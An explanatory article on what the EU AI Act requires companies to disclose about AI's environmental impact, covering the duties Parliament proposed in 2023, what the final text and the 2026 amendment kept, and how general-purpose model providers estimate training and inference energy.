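# Environmental disclosure under the EU AI Act

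## What the AI Act regulates and where it mentions the environment

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and, like any EU regulation, binds companies directly, without each member state first passing its own law. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and requires developers of large general models to keep records about them. Its first article lists environmental protection among its purposes. AI needs growing amounts of electricity, water and minerals. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024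 and that their demand will double by 2030. Those figures cover all data centres, including the many that do little AI work.

The Act places few environmental duties on companies, and one of them is explicit and binding. Developers of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems, such as a large language model) must record its known or estimated energy consumption in technical documentation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation, but nobody has to publish it. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have duties that relate only indirectly to computing resources or environmental harm. The Act creates no general duty to publish the environmental impact of AI. SDIA's *Article 1*, a commentary from an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure,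 reasonably calls the checklist of company obligations "meager".

No article of the Act requires companies to report on their environmental impact, but the belief that it does is common and has reached the academic literature. In *Imposing AI*, a study of how software companies push AI features on their users, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) write that the Act "requires companies to report on the environmental impact of their activities". Two sentences later they add that it does not require companies to disclose energy or water consumption. They are right about water, and right about energy if "disclose" means publish. However, the provider of a general-purpose model must record an energy figure and give it to the AI Office on request. The mistaken claim about reporting is a side remark and does not affect the paper's findings about interfaces.

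### Systems, models and the companies behind them

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, and a separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models. The amended text, set out with the changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot is an AI system built on a language model, and other companies may build quite different systems on the same model.

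A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. If an employer buys a tool for screening CVs, the employer is the deployer and the software firm that sells the tool is the provider of the system. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company is the provider of the model. An American or Chinese company that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as a French one. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

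The Act also covers importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the representatives of foreign providers. It does not cover data-centre operators or chip makers unless they also act in one of the covered roles. This matters for the environment because the electricity and cooling water are used in data centres, and most of the minerals are used in hardware. The Act can address that consumption only through documentation from companies that provide or use the AI. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A company that trains a model and then abandons it therefore does not have to document it, regardless of how much power the training used.

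For systems, the rules tighten with the risk, which the Act defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity:

- Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright.
- High-risk systems may go on sale, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment beforehand. These are either AI safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (or such products themselves), or systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring.
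- Chatbots and generators of synthetic images or text carry lighter transparency duties, such as marking their output as artificial.
- Other systems are largely free of obligations.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their reach or capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

Energy use has almost no effect on how the AI Act classifies a system by risk. Exemptions from the high-risk class depend on whether a system poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An image generator that runs on thousands of chips for millions of users can therefore fall under the light transparency rules, while a small program that ranks job applicants on a single server is high-risk.

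White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's overview from 2025, notes that energy consumption is among the factors that can lead to a model being classified as having systemic risk, and infers that providers have an extra reason to keep it low. That incentive is probably weak. The relevant annex treats the energy used in training as one way of estimating how much computation went into a model, and the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Using less electricity per operation doesn't change the number of operations, so it doesn't keep a model below the threshold.

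The Commission, through the AI Office, has sole authority over general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, supervise most AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, gave the AI Office exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions for systems built on a group's own model include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain uses by police, border authorities and banks. A company that trains a language model and sells a chatbot based on it therefore deals with the AI Office for both, while a start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's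 model deals with a national authority. According to White & Case, breaches of the energy-related provisions can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Act applies in stages, and the Omnibus moved some of them. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records. The lawmakers' main reason was delay elsewhere. The technical standards that providers of high-risk systems were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The timetable now looks like this:

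| Date | What starts to apply or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first bans, and rules on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the energy entry |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for non-consensual sexual imagery and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
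| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the uses that Annex III lists (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027); first Commission report on energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the rules applied |
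| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of certain large EU information systems |

As of December 2026, the requirement to document energy consumption already applies to any general-purpose model placed on the market since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply for at least another year.

Older high-risk systems may be exempt for longer. If a system reached the market before its rules apply, its provider has to comply only once the design changes significantly, unless the system is for public authorities. According to the Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a provider that has lawfully sold one copy by then can keep selling the same model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could in principle stay outside the documentation rules for years.

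The Omnibus changed no environmental provision. It left unchanged the purpose clause, the article requiring documentation of general-purpose models, the annexes that specify what technical documentation contains, and the article requiring the Commission to report on energy-efficiency standards. The European Parliament and Council amended two articles with environmental content, but on other matters. They added a request to Article 40, which covers standards on energy and resource use, for standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together. They also told authorities, in Article 95 on voluntary codes of conduct, to consider the needs of "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business.

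The Omnibus's indirect effects are more noticeable. It delayed the high-risk rules, including whatever they contribute on computing resources or environmental harm, by sixteen months for systems such as hiring tools and by twelve months for AI in regulated products. It also allowed small mid-caps to fill in a simplified version of the high-risk documentation, as smaller firms already could. Finally, it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and so give it general validity across the EU. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which contains a form for recording energy consumption, therefore remains a voluntary way of showing compliance.

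### Purpose, permission and duty

The word "environment" appears a fair number of times in the Act, but most of these mentions do not regulate AI's environmental footprint.

The most prominent mention of the environment is in Article 1, which sets out the law's purpose. The Act is meant to improve the internal market and encourage the use of trustworthy AI, while strongly protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) repeat the phrase three times in their first eight paragraphs. The third time they add "as recognised and protected by Union law", which refers to protection that already exists in other laws. Environmental protection appears here as one of the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, but some later summaries omit it.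 The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), mentions democracy and the rule of law but not environmental protection when it describes the Act's purpose, though a footnote lists the Charter's article on the environment among the rights that the Act should promote. The omission has no legal effect, since Article 1 still contains the words.

Elsewhere, Recital 4 of the Act lists potential benefits of AI for energy efficiency, environmental monitoring, biodiversity and climate change mitigation. Recital 5 covers the harm AI may cause, including "physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". This list does not name environmental harm, but it is open-ended and so does not exclude it. Neither recital mentions the electricity that AI consumes.

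Two articles apply this view by loosening rules for AI with an environmental use. Under Article 46, a national authority may, for exceptional reasons such as environmental protection, allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete. An authority might use this power to get a flood-forecasting system running during an emergency. Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, controlled schemes in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Under strict conditions, it lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop systems in the public interest, in areas including pollution, biodiversity, climate change and energy sustainability. Neither article requires the developer to state how much energy the system itself consumes, so energy use does not affect whether a system qualifies.

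Several of the remaining binding provisions apply only to public bodies. The Commission must ask Europe's standards organisations for standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that these standards have not yet been delivered, so there are no detailed requirements for documenting efficiency. The Commission and member states must also encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover how to assess and minimise the environmental impact of AI systems. In its August 2028 report on progress with the standards, the Commission must consider whether further measures, which could be binding, are needed.

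The Act requires companies to document the energy consumption of general-purpose models and gives them indirect environmental duties for high-risk systems. For example, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, including those that cause "serious harm to property or the environment". An incident or malfunction must lead to the harm, so this duty would cover a control system that fails and releases chemicals into a river, but not the ordinary electricity consumption of a system that works as intended.

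Article 1 sets out the Act's purpose but does not create a reporting duty by itself, because it does not specify who must report, what the report must contain, who receives it or what happens if it is not submitted. Its second paragraph lists the kinds of rule that the Act lays down, including bans, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and rules for general-purpose models, and a company's obligations have to come from one of those. By contrast, the article on general-purpose models names the provider, the document, the annex that lists the contents and the authority that may ask for it.

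Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU to build a high level of environmental protection into its own policies. Lawyers class it as a principle, so courts may use it to interpret legislation or to judge whether legislation is valid, but nobody can sue a company on the basis of Article 37 alone. Authorities cannot fine a company under it either, because they can punish only the breach of an obligation that the law states clearly enough for the company to know it in advance.

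EU courts routinely interpret unclear provisions in light of a law's aims, so the purpose clause in Article 1 can still affect how the Act's requirements are read. If a provider argued that a careless guess satisfies the energy entry, the AI Office could cite the aim of environmental protection to argue for a stricter reading. It could not use Article 1 to demand a figure for water use, because no annex mentions one.

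### What a company measures and who sees it

Disclosure rules differ in what they require a company to measure and in who can see the results. Two rules can differ on both points even if each is described as "environmental reporting".

An environmental figure may measure energy, usually in kilowatt-hours, or carbon, meaning the greenhouse gases that result from producing that energy. It may also measure water, which data centres use for cooling and power stations use to generate electricity, or embodied impact, meaning the emissions, water and minerals involved in making the hardware. For the first three, it also matters whether the figure covers training, the computation that produces a model, or inference, the computation each time somebody uses it. Beignon and colleagues cite an estimate by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker that, for ChatGPT, inference overtakes training in energy use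 within a few weeks. If that is even roughly right, a training figure for a popular product leaves out most of its consumption.

A regulator can check whether the figure exists and is plausible. A business customer who sees it, such as a software firm choosing between two language models, can consider it when buying. If the figure is published, researchers, journalists and competitors can compare companies and catch errors. The energy entry for general-purpose models goes to the regulator, and only on request, so it can support enforcement but can hardly influence purchases.

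Energy is the quantity that the Act names, and it is tempting to treat it as a stand-in for climate impact. The conversion depends on where the electricity comes from:

emissions = energy used × carbon intensity of the electricity

Suppose that training a model takes 1 gigawatt-hour (one million kilowatt-hours). On a grid that emits 50 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, typical of a country that runs mostly on nuclear or hydroelectric power, the training run emits 50 tonnes. On a grid that emits 500 grams, with a lot of coal and gas, the same run emits 500 tonnes, but the energy entry in the model's file would be the same in both cases.

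Beignon and colleagues cite a study by Berthelot and colleagues of a service built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which put its energy footprint at 2.48 gigawatt-hours and its emissions at 360 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The same amount of electricity would produce 124 tonnes on one of the two example grids and 1,240 tonnes on the other. The study also found an effect on metal scarcity equal to that of making 5,659 smartphones, which even an accurate electricity figure would not reveal. A carbon figure alone does not show why emissions changed. If a company's emissions halve from one year to the next, it may have halved its electricity use or moved the same computation to a cleaner grid.

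## The environmental duties Parliament proposed in 2023 and what became of them

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that imposed environmental duties at almost every stage, from designing a system to deciding to use it. Most of these duties did not survive the negotiations that followed. EU laws normally start as a proposal from the Commission. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide what changes they want, and negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the Commission's proposal of April 2021 beside the Council's position of December 2022 and Parliament's of June 2023.

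The Commission's proposal contained little about AI's own footprint. It mentioned environmental sustainability as a possible topic for voluntary codes of conduct. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to report incidents that seriously damaged the environment, and to document the computing resources used to develop, train and test a system. An engineer could have used that documentation to roughly estimate the energy used.

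Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the legislative file of the European Parliament and Council. The amended text, published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), includes protecting the environment "from harmful effects of artificial intelligence systems" in the law's purpose.

Parliament had already trimmed some of the environmental duties before adopting its text. FEDMA's *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023), a document from a marketing trade association, reproduces an earlier compromise with an article on the "Sustainability of high-risk AI systems". The article would have required providers to design high-risk systems to use less energy and fewer resources and to produce less waste. The adopted text made this a binding duty only for foundation models, roughly what the final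 Act calls general-purpose AI models. For other systems, it appeared only in a recital.

### What companies would have had to record

The broadest amendment, Article 4a, applied to everyone with a role under the law, from model developers to employers using a hiring tool. They were to make "best efforts" to follow six general principles, including "social and environmental well-being", which meant developing and using AI in a "sustainable and environmentally friendly manner". The principle did not require any written record that a regulator or the public could read. The monitoring it mentioned covered long-term effects on "the individual, society and democracy", not the environment. For systems that were neither high-risk nor foundation models, companies could follow the principles through standards or voluntary codes, "without creating new obligations". *The European Parliament's amendments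 to the AI Act* (Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger, 2023), an assessment for the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, found that the principles gave companies no clear incentives.

Article 9, on risk management, was more concrete. It would have required providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate risks to the environment alongside risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to document any significant decisions they took. Regulators could have checked this in the technical documentation. Providers would also have had to tell deployers which risks remained and state in the instructions for use which circumstances could endanger the environment. For example, the maker of a system that manages a city's water supply would have had to assess whether a wrong setting could drain a river, and warn the utility if it could.

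Article 12(2a) covered ordinary energy consumption. It would have required providers to build high-risk systems that could, in every phase of the lifecycle, log energy consumption and measure or calculate resource use and environmental impact. An amendment to Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, added an entry for the energy a system consumed during development and the energy its provider expected it to consume in use. The documentation would therefore have given regulators only a forecast of consumption in use. The measured figures would have stayed in the logs, with the provider or the deployer, unless an authority asked for them.

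Parliament also saw that such figures are of little use if every company calculates them differently. In its recitals, it wanted them to be "comprehensible, comparable and verifiable", and Article 41(1c) required the Commission to develop a common method for reporting energy and resource consumption. Further guidelines were to cover carbon footprints.

Three of the duties in Article 28b, on foundation models, concerned the environment:

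- Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable environmental risks, and document the ones they could not remove.
- They had to design models with the capability to measure and log energy and resource consumption and, where technically feasible, other environmental impacts over the whole lifecycle.
- They had to apply standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste, but only once those standards existed.

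The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the standards are still missing, so the duty to reduce energy use would probably have no effect yet, even if Parliament's proposal had been adopted. The duty to measure did not depend on those standards.

Under Parliament's proposal, national authorities could have requested a foundation model's technical documentation for ten years. The public would have seen less than the authorities, but more than it sees today, because providers would have had to register each foundation model in an EU database. The entry would have listed the computing power and training time the model required, along with its remaining risks. An outsider who knew the hardware could have roughly estimated the training energy from that entry.

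The fifth duty would have required deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 29a) before using most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The assessment had to cover the "reasonably foreseeable adverse impact of the use of the system on the environment". Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms had to notify the national authority and consult the people affected. Public authorities and the largest platform companies had to publish a summary of the assessment. A deployer that could not work out a plan to mitigate the risks was not allowed to use the system.

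This assessment would not have applied to AI in critical infrastructure, such as the management of water, gas and electricity supplies, even though this was the one area in which Parliament wanted a significant risk to the environment to make a system high-risk. The operators whose systems were most likely to damage the environment would therefore not have had to assess that damage.

### What the final text kept

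Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved the resulting text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the legislative file of the European Parliament and Council. Many articles have new numbers in the final Act, so the provision on codes of conduct, Article 69 in the earlier drafts, is now Article 95.

| Matter | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
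|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental well-being as a principle | None | Best efforts by all operators (Article 4a) | Moved to a recital, as a basis for voluntary codes |
| Risk management for high-risk systems | "Known and foreseeable risks", not further specified | Environment named (Article 9) | Dropped: health, safety and fundamental rights only |
| Energy logging in high-risk systems | None | Required by design (Article 12(2a)) | Dropped as a duty; resource use moved to standards (Article 40) |
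| High-risk technical documentation | Computing resources for development | Energy in development and expected energy in use, replacing the computing entry | Energy entry dropped; computing entry restored (Annex IV) |
| Foundation or general-purpose models | No separate rules | Measure, log and, once standards exist, reduce (Article 28b) | Weakened: record known or estimated energy (Article 53, Annex XI); efficient development moved to standards |
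| Deployer's impact assessment | None | Environmental impact included (Article 29a) | Assessment kept for fewer deployers (Article 27); environmental item dropped |
| Environmental harm as a ground for high-risk status | None | For critical infrastructure, and for adding new uses later | Dropped |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | May cover environmental sustainability | Evaluate AI's contribution to sustainability | Kept: may cover assessing and minimising environmental impact (Article 95) |
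| Serious incidents | Include serious damage to the environment, and near misses | The same | Kept for actual harm; near misses dropped |

For high-risk systems, the outcome is close to the Commission's original proposal. The technical documentation again asks for computing resources and not for energy.

The principle of environmental well-being remains almost word for word in Recital 27, which is not legally binding. Parliament's 2023 proposal had placed it in Article 4a. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council used that number for a rule on processing sensitive personal data to detect bias.

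Moving Parliament's duty to reduce energy use into standards removed the legal obligation. Under Parliament's text, a standard on energy use would have set out how companies could meet that obligation. The final Article 40 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) instructs the Commission to request documents on "reporting and documentation processes to improve AI systems' resource performance". No article requires a provider to improve that performance, so a company that ignores a future efficiency standard would not break any efficiency rule.

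The result for general-purpose models is more mixed. The final Act requires a foundation model's documentation to include an energy figure, which Parliament's text did not, and it allows higher fines than the €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover that Parliament had proposed. But it drops Parliament's requirement that providers give models the capability to measure and log energy, as well as the model's entry in the public database. Parliament's Article 28b also covered all open-source models, whereas the final Act exempts many of them from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

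### The missing explanation

The adopted texts give no reasons for these cuts. A law's recitals explain only the rules it contains. In a footnote to its position of March 2024, the European Parliament (2024) noted only that the position "replaces the amendments adopted on 14 June 2023". The Heinrich Böll Foundation's commentary *The EU AI Act and environmental protection* lists the cuts in detail but does not report any negotiator's reasons either.

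In their starting positions, the Commission and the Council both wanted to leave environmental sustainability to voluntary codes. The Council added energy-efficient programming as an example of what the codes might cover, and that example is now in Article 95. Parliament was therefore the only one of the three institutions that had asked for binding environmental duties on providers' energy use.

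The talks on foundation models were also difficult for reasons that had little to do with the environment. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper calling for self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, a view that many European AI companies shared. By early December, negotiators were working from the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft that gave general-purpose models a separate title, with rules for classifying some of them as posing systemic risk. Parliament's negotiators may have given up environmental duties to keep any binding rules for these models, but that is a guess.

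### Were the lost duties worth having?

In a brief written during the negotiations in September 2023, Gailhofer and his co-authors urged negotiators to adopt the environmental provisions as widely as possible. They argued that the duties were technically feasible. Large cloud companies already gave customers data on energy use and emissions, software for estimating a program's consumption was available, and the documentation for the open language model BLOOM included energy information. The brief advocates stronger rules, but it argues carefully. Its evidence is good for companies that train their own models or rent computing power directly, but weaker for a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model and sees only a bill for the text it processes. Such a firm would have needed figures from its supplier, which Parliament's text would have required it to obtain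 by contract.

The brief also cites research finding that the choice of model, data centre and processor can cut a carbon footprint by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This is a reason to make companies examine their energy consumption, though an energy log would not show any part of the saving that comes from cleaner electricity.

Gailhofer and colleagues were more critical of the amendments' scope. Most of the duties applied to high-risk systems, and the law classes systems as high-risk "for entirely different reasons" than their environmental relevance. They wanted to add AI that controls hazardous industrial plants and water facilities. They also suggested requiring commercial AI services above a certain size to disclose their environmental impact. The threshold could be, for example, a continuous power demand of 10 kilowatts, about what one server with eight high-end AI chips draws at full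 load. Disclosure by these services would then have depended on energy use instead of risk class.

The objection to the scope also supports the case against the high-risk logging duty. An energy log for a small hiring tool takes the provider some effort and gives a regulator almost no information about AI's footprint, so anyone worried about compliance costs could fairly say it isn't worth it. That duty was probably the least serious loss among Parliament's proposals. Losing measurement for foundation models was more serious, because those models account for much more computation and Parliament's text covered their use as well as their training.

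After Parliament approved the final text, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, published a commentary calling the result a "missed opportunity", though the views are the author's and not necessarily the foundation's. The commentary slightly overstates what Parliament had asked for by describing the environmental item in the impact assessment as a "measurement", when Article 29a would have accepted a description in words. Its criticism of the replacements is more persuasive. Many members of standards bodies come from for-profit companies, which have little reason to favour solutions that reduce environmental impact but raise costs. Following the standards is mostly voluntary, and companies do not have to publish the self-assessments that show whether they did. On codes of conduct, the commentary cites the EU's earlier voluntary code on disinformation, which scholars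 have repeatedly criticised as ineffective. The comparison is loose because that code dealt with content on social platforms, but the Council and Commission offered no example of a voluntary code that had reduced a digital industry's energy use.

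## The energy figure that general-purpose model providers must record

The duty to record energy consumption comes from Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act. *Article 53*, the European Commission's online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model" (paragraph 1(a)). This documentation must contain at least the information listed in Annex XI, and the provider must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

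The first section of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* applies to every provider under this duty, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Point 2(d) covers the training time and the computing resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the consumption may base the figure on "information about computational resources used".

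A provider may use an estimate only where the model's energy consumption is unknown. A provider with meter readings should therefore record them and cannot substitute a lower estimate. But providers are not obliged to install a meter, and the annex does not specify a unit, a level of accuracy or which equipment to count. The Commission has the power to set a measurement method but has not yet done so. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies some of these details. Its documentation form requires a training figure in megawatt-hours, with at least two significant figures and a short description of the method, though it excuses providers who lack critical information from a supplier.

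### An estimate for Llama 3.1

A provider without meter readings can estimate training energy like this:

energy = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × chip power × PUE

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads.

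Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, to estimate the training energy in two ways. The first estimate starts from the number of operations. Training took about 3.8×10^25 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta used. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, training needs 26.7 million chip-hours, which makes 18.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at the chip's rated power of 700 watts. The second estimate starts from the chip-hours in Meta's model card, the fact sheet that accompanies the model. The card lists 30.84 million chip-hours, which makes 21.6 GWh at 700 watts.

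The first estimate is about 13% lower than the second. The chip-hours on the model card imply an average utilisation of about 35%, so they probably include restarts, idle time or other work that the engineers' percentages leave out. The gap is this small only because Meta published a realistic utilisation. A provider that assumed 50% would get 14.9 GWh, and one that used the chip's uncorrected top speed would get 7.5 GWh, about a third of the figure from chip-hours.

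The Commission allows a 30% margin of error when providers estimate computation, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a summary for lawyers. The margin applies to the count of operations, which is used to decide whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and not to the energy entry. An error in that count would still affect any energy estimate based on it.

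Which equipment is measured matters more than which route is chosen. Alder, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, compare measurement at the level of the chip, the server and the whole data centre. Chip sensors are easy to read but miss the rest of the server, such as its memory and fans. A figure for the whole data centre includes cooling, but it mixes the model's efficiency with the building's. They recommend measuring at server level and reporting the PUE separately. For providers that can only estimate, they suggest using the hardware maker's figures for peak power. That is about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which puts the energy for Meta's chip-hours at 38.6 GWh.

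| Basis of the estimate | Computing equipment only | With a PUE of 1.1 | With a PUE of 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, 40% utilisation, chips only | 18.7 GWh | 20.5 GWh | 29.5 GWh |
| Chip-hours, chips only | 21.6 GWh | 23.7 GWh | 34.1 GWh |
| Chip-hours, whole servers at peak power | 38.6 GWh | 42.4 GWh | 60.9 GWh |

The higher PUE is the 2023 global average that Alder and colleagues cite, and the lower one is a plausible value for a large modern data centre. The server figures are probably too high, because servers do not always draw peak power, and the chip figures are probably too low, because they leave out the rest of the server. A provider could report any number in the table as this model's "estimated energy consumption". Two providers with identical training runs could therefore enter figures that differ by a factor of two without either breaking a rule, and the AI Office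 would have to read their method notes to find out why.

Both routes leave out most of the experiments and abandoned runs that come before the final training run. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give providers some support for this exclusion, because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large training run that builds its general capabilities. Neither route counts the energy used to make the chips or to run the model after release.

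### Does "energy consumption of the model" include inference?

The wording favours including inference. Point 2(e) is not limited to training, while the line directly above it covers the resources "used to train the model". Better Regulation's *Annex XIII*, which lists the Act's criteria for systemic risk, refers to "estimated energy consumption for the training". The lawmakers evidently specified training energy when they meant only that. In ordinary speech, too, a car's fuel consumption means the fuel it burns on the road, not the fuel used to build it.

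The context gives less support for counting energy used after training. Point 2 opens by requiring a description of the model's elements and "relevant information of the process for the development", which seems to mean training. The sentence on estimates refers to computing resources "used", much as the point on training does. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's summary, the standards planned under the Act for high-risk systems concern consumption over the lifecycle, but those for general-purpose models concern only energy-efficient development. Parliament's 2023 text expressly covered a foundation model's whole lifecycle, whereas the final text does not. A provider could use these four points to build a respectable case for recording only training energy.

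One weakness in this argument is that the opening words of point 2 cannot limit the whole list to training. The list also includes items that have little to do with development, such as the infrastructure a customer needs to build the model into a product.

The total energy used to run a model is hard to include in the file, which must exist when the model reaches the market, before any customer has used it. But the annex accepts estimates, and the European Commission's guidelines require providers to keep the file current throughout the model's lifecycle, which the guidelines define as including its use. A provider could also measure the energy needed for a standard task before release, as carmakers do for fuel consumption. If customers download the model and run it on their own machines, the provider cannot know the total even after release, but it could still state the energy needed for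 a standard task.

The Act's purpose supports a broad reading. If the energy used for inference overtakes the energy used for training within weeks for a popular product, as the ChatGPT estimate in the first section suggests, an entry limited to training would omit most of the model's consumption. Article 53(5) adds the more specific aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". A figure per task fits that aim better than a yearly total, which would mostly reflect the model's popularity. However, the purpose can only help to choose between meanings that the text allows, and the Commission would struggle to fine a company for choosing the narrower one while the text remains this unclear.

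Alder and colleagues read the energy entry as limited to development, without arguing the point in detail, and call the exclusion of inference "a significant oversight". They propose a "novel interpretation" of a different requirement. Annexes XI and XII both require a description of the technical means for integrating the model, and they argue that this should include the hardware it needs. A business customer could then estimate the energy for inference. This would work fairly well for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it would fail for most commercial models, which customers use over the internet without seeing the hardware. On the Code's form, published the year after their paper, providers of such models are to enter "N/A" under required hardware. Alder and colleagues call it "unclear" whether courts, agencies and companies will adopt their reading.

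A later version of *AI, Climate, and Transparency* adds initial observations on the Code but still lists the exclusion of inference among the Act's shortcomings. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025) also concludes that the documentation duties largely neglect inference. Le Goff bases this conclusion on another paper by the same four researchers, so his view adds little independent support.

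The Code's drafters took the opposite view. According to a footnote in the form, the "energy consumption of the model" covers both training and inference. But because the energy used for inference depends on more than the model, the form requires providers to enter, for inference, only the amount of computation for a task they describe. The Code is not law, and under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the annex means. But the Commission has announced that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so for them the footnote matters more in practice than the academic debate.

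The Commission has also treated inference as relevant in its later work. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation on how to measure energy across development, training and use that referred to the Annex XI duty. This is weaker evidence than the footnote because the consultation also covered AI systems and a possible energy label, neither of which depends on how the annex is interpreted.

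The energy entry probably covers inference in some form, because the contrast with point 2(d) and Annex XIII is otherwise hard to explain. It is much less certain that a provider must record inference in kilowatt-hours. A provider that followed the Code and recorded only the computation used for inference would have a good defence.

Computation is a poor measure of energy use, though. The form gives generating 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) as an example of a task. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter, the numbers that a model learns in training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so the task takes about 8×10^16 operations. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, that is about 0.04 kilowatt-hours. But chips that generate text one token at a time are often idle while they fetch data from memory, and at 5% utilisation the same task takes 0.32 kilowatt-hours,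 although the entry in the form would be the same.

To calculate total inference energy from the energy used per task, the AI Office would also need the number of tokens the model generates, which the form has no entry for. Llama 3.1 would have to generate about 54 trillion tokens at the lower energy rate, or just under 7 trillion at the higher one, before inference matched the 21.6 GWh used in training. The AI Office therefore cannot tell from a completed form whether a model has used more energy in training or in operation.

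### Which models need an entry, and from when

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training at that threshold would use about 57 megawatt-hours of electricity at Llama 3.1's chip energy per operation, and less on newer chips.

Specialised models fall outside the Article 53 duty to record energy use, even when their training compute exceeds the threshold. The guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. It is not general-purpose because it can do only one kind of task.

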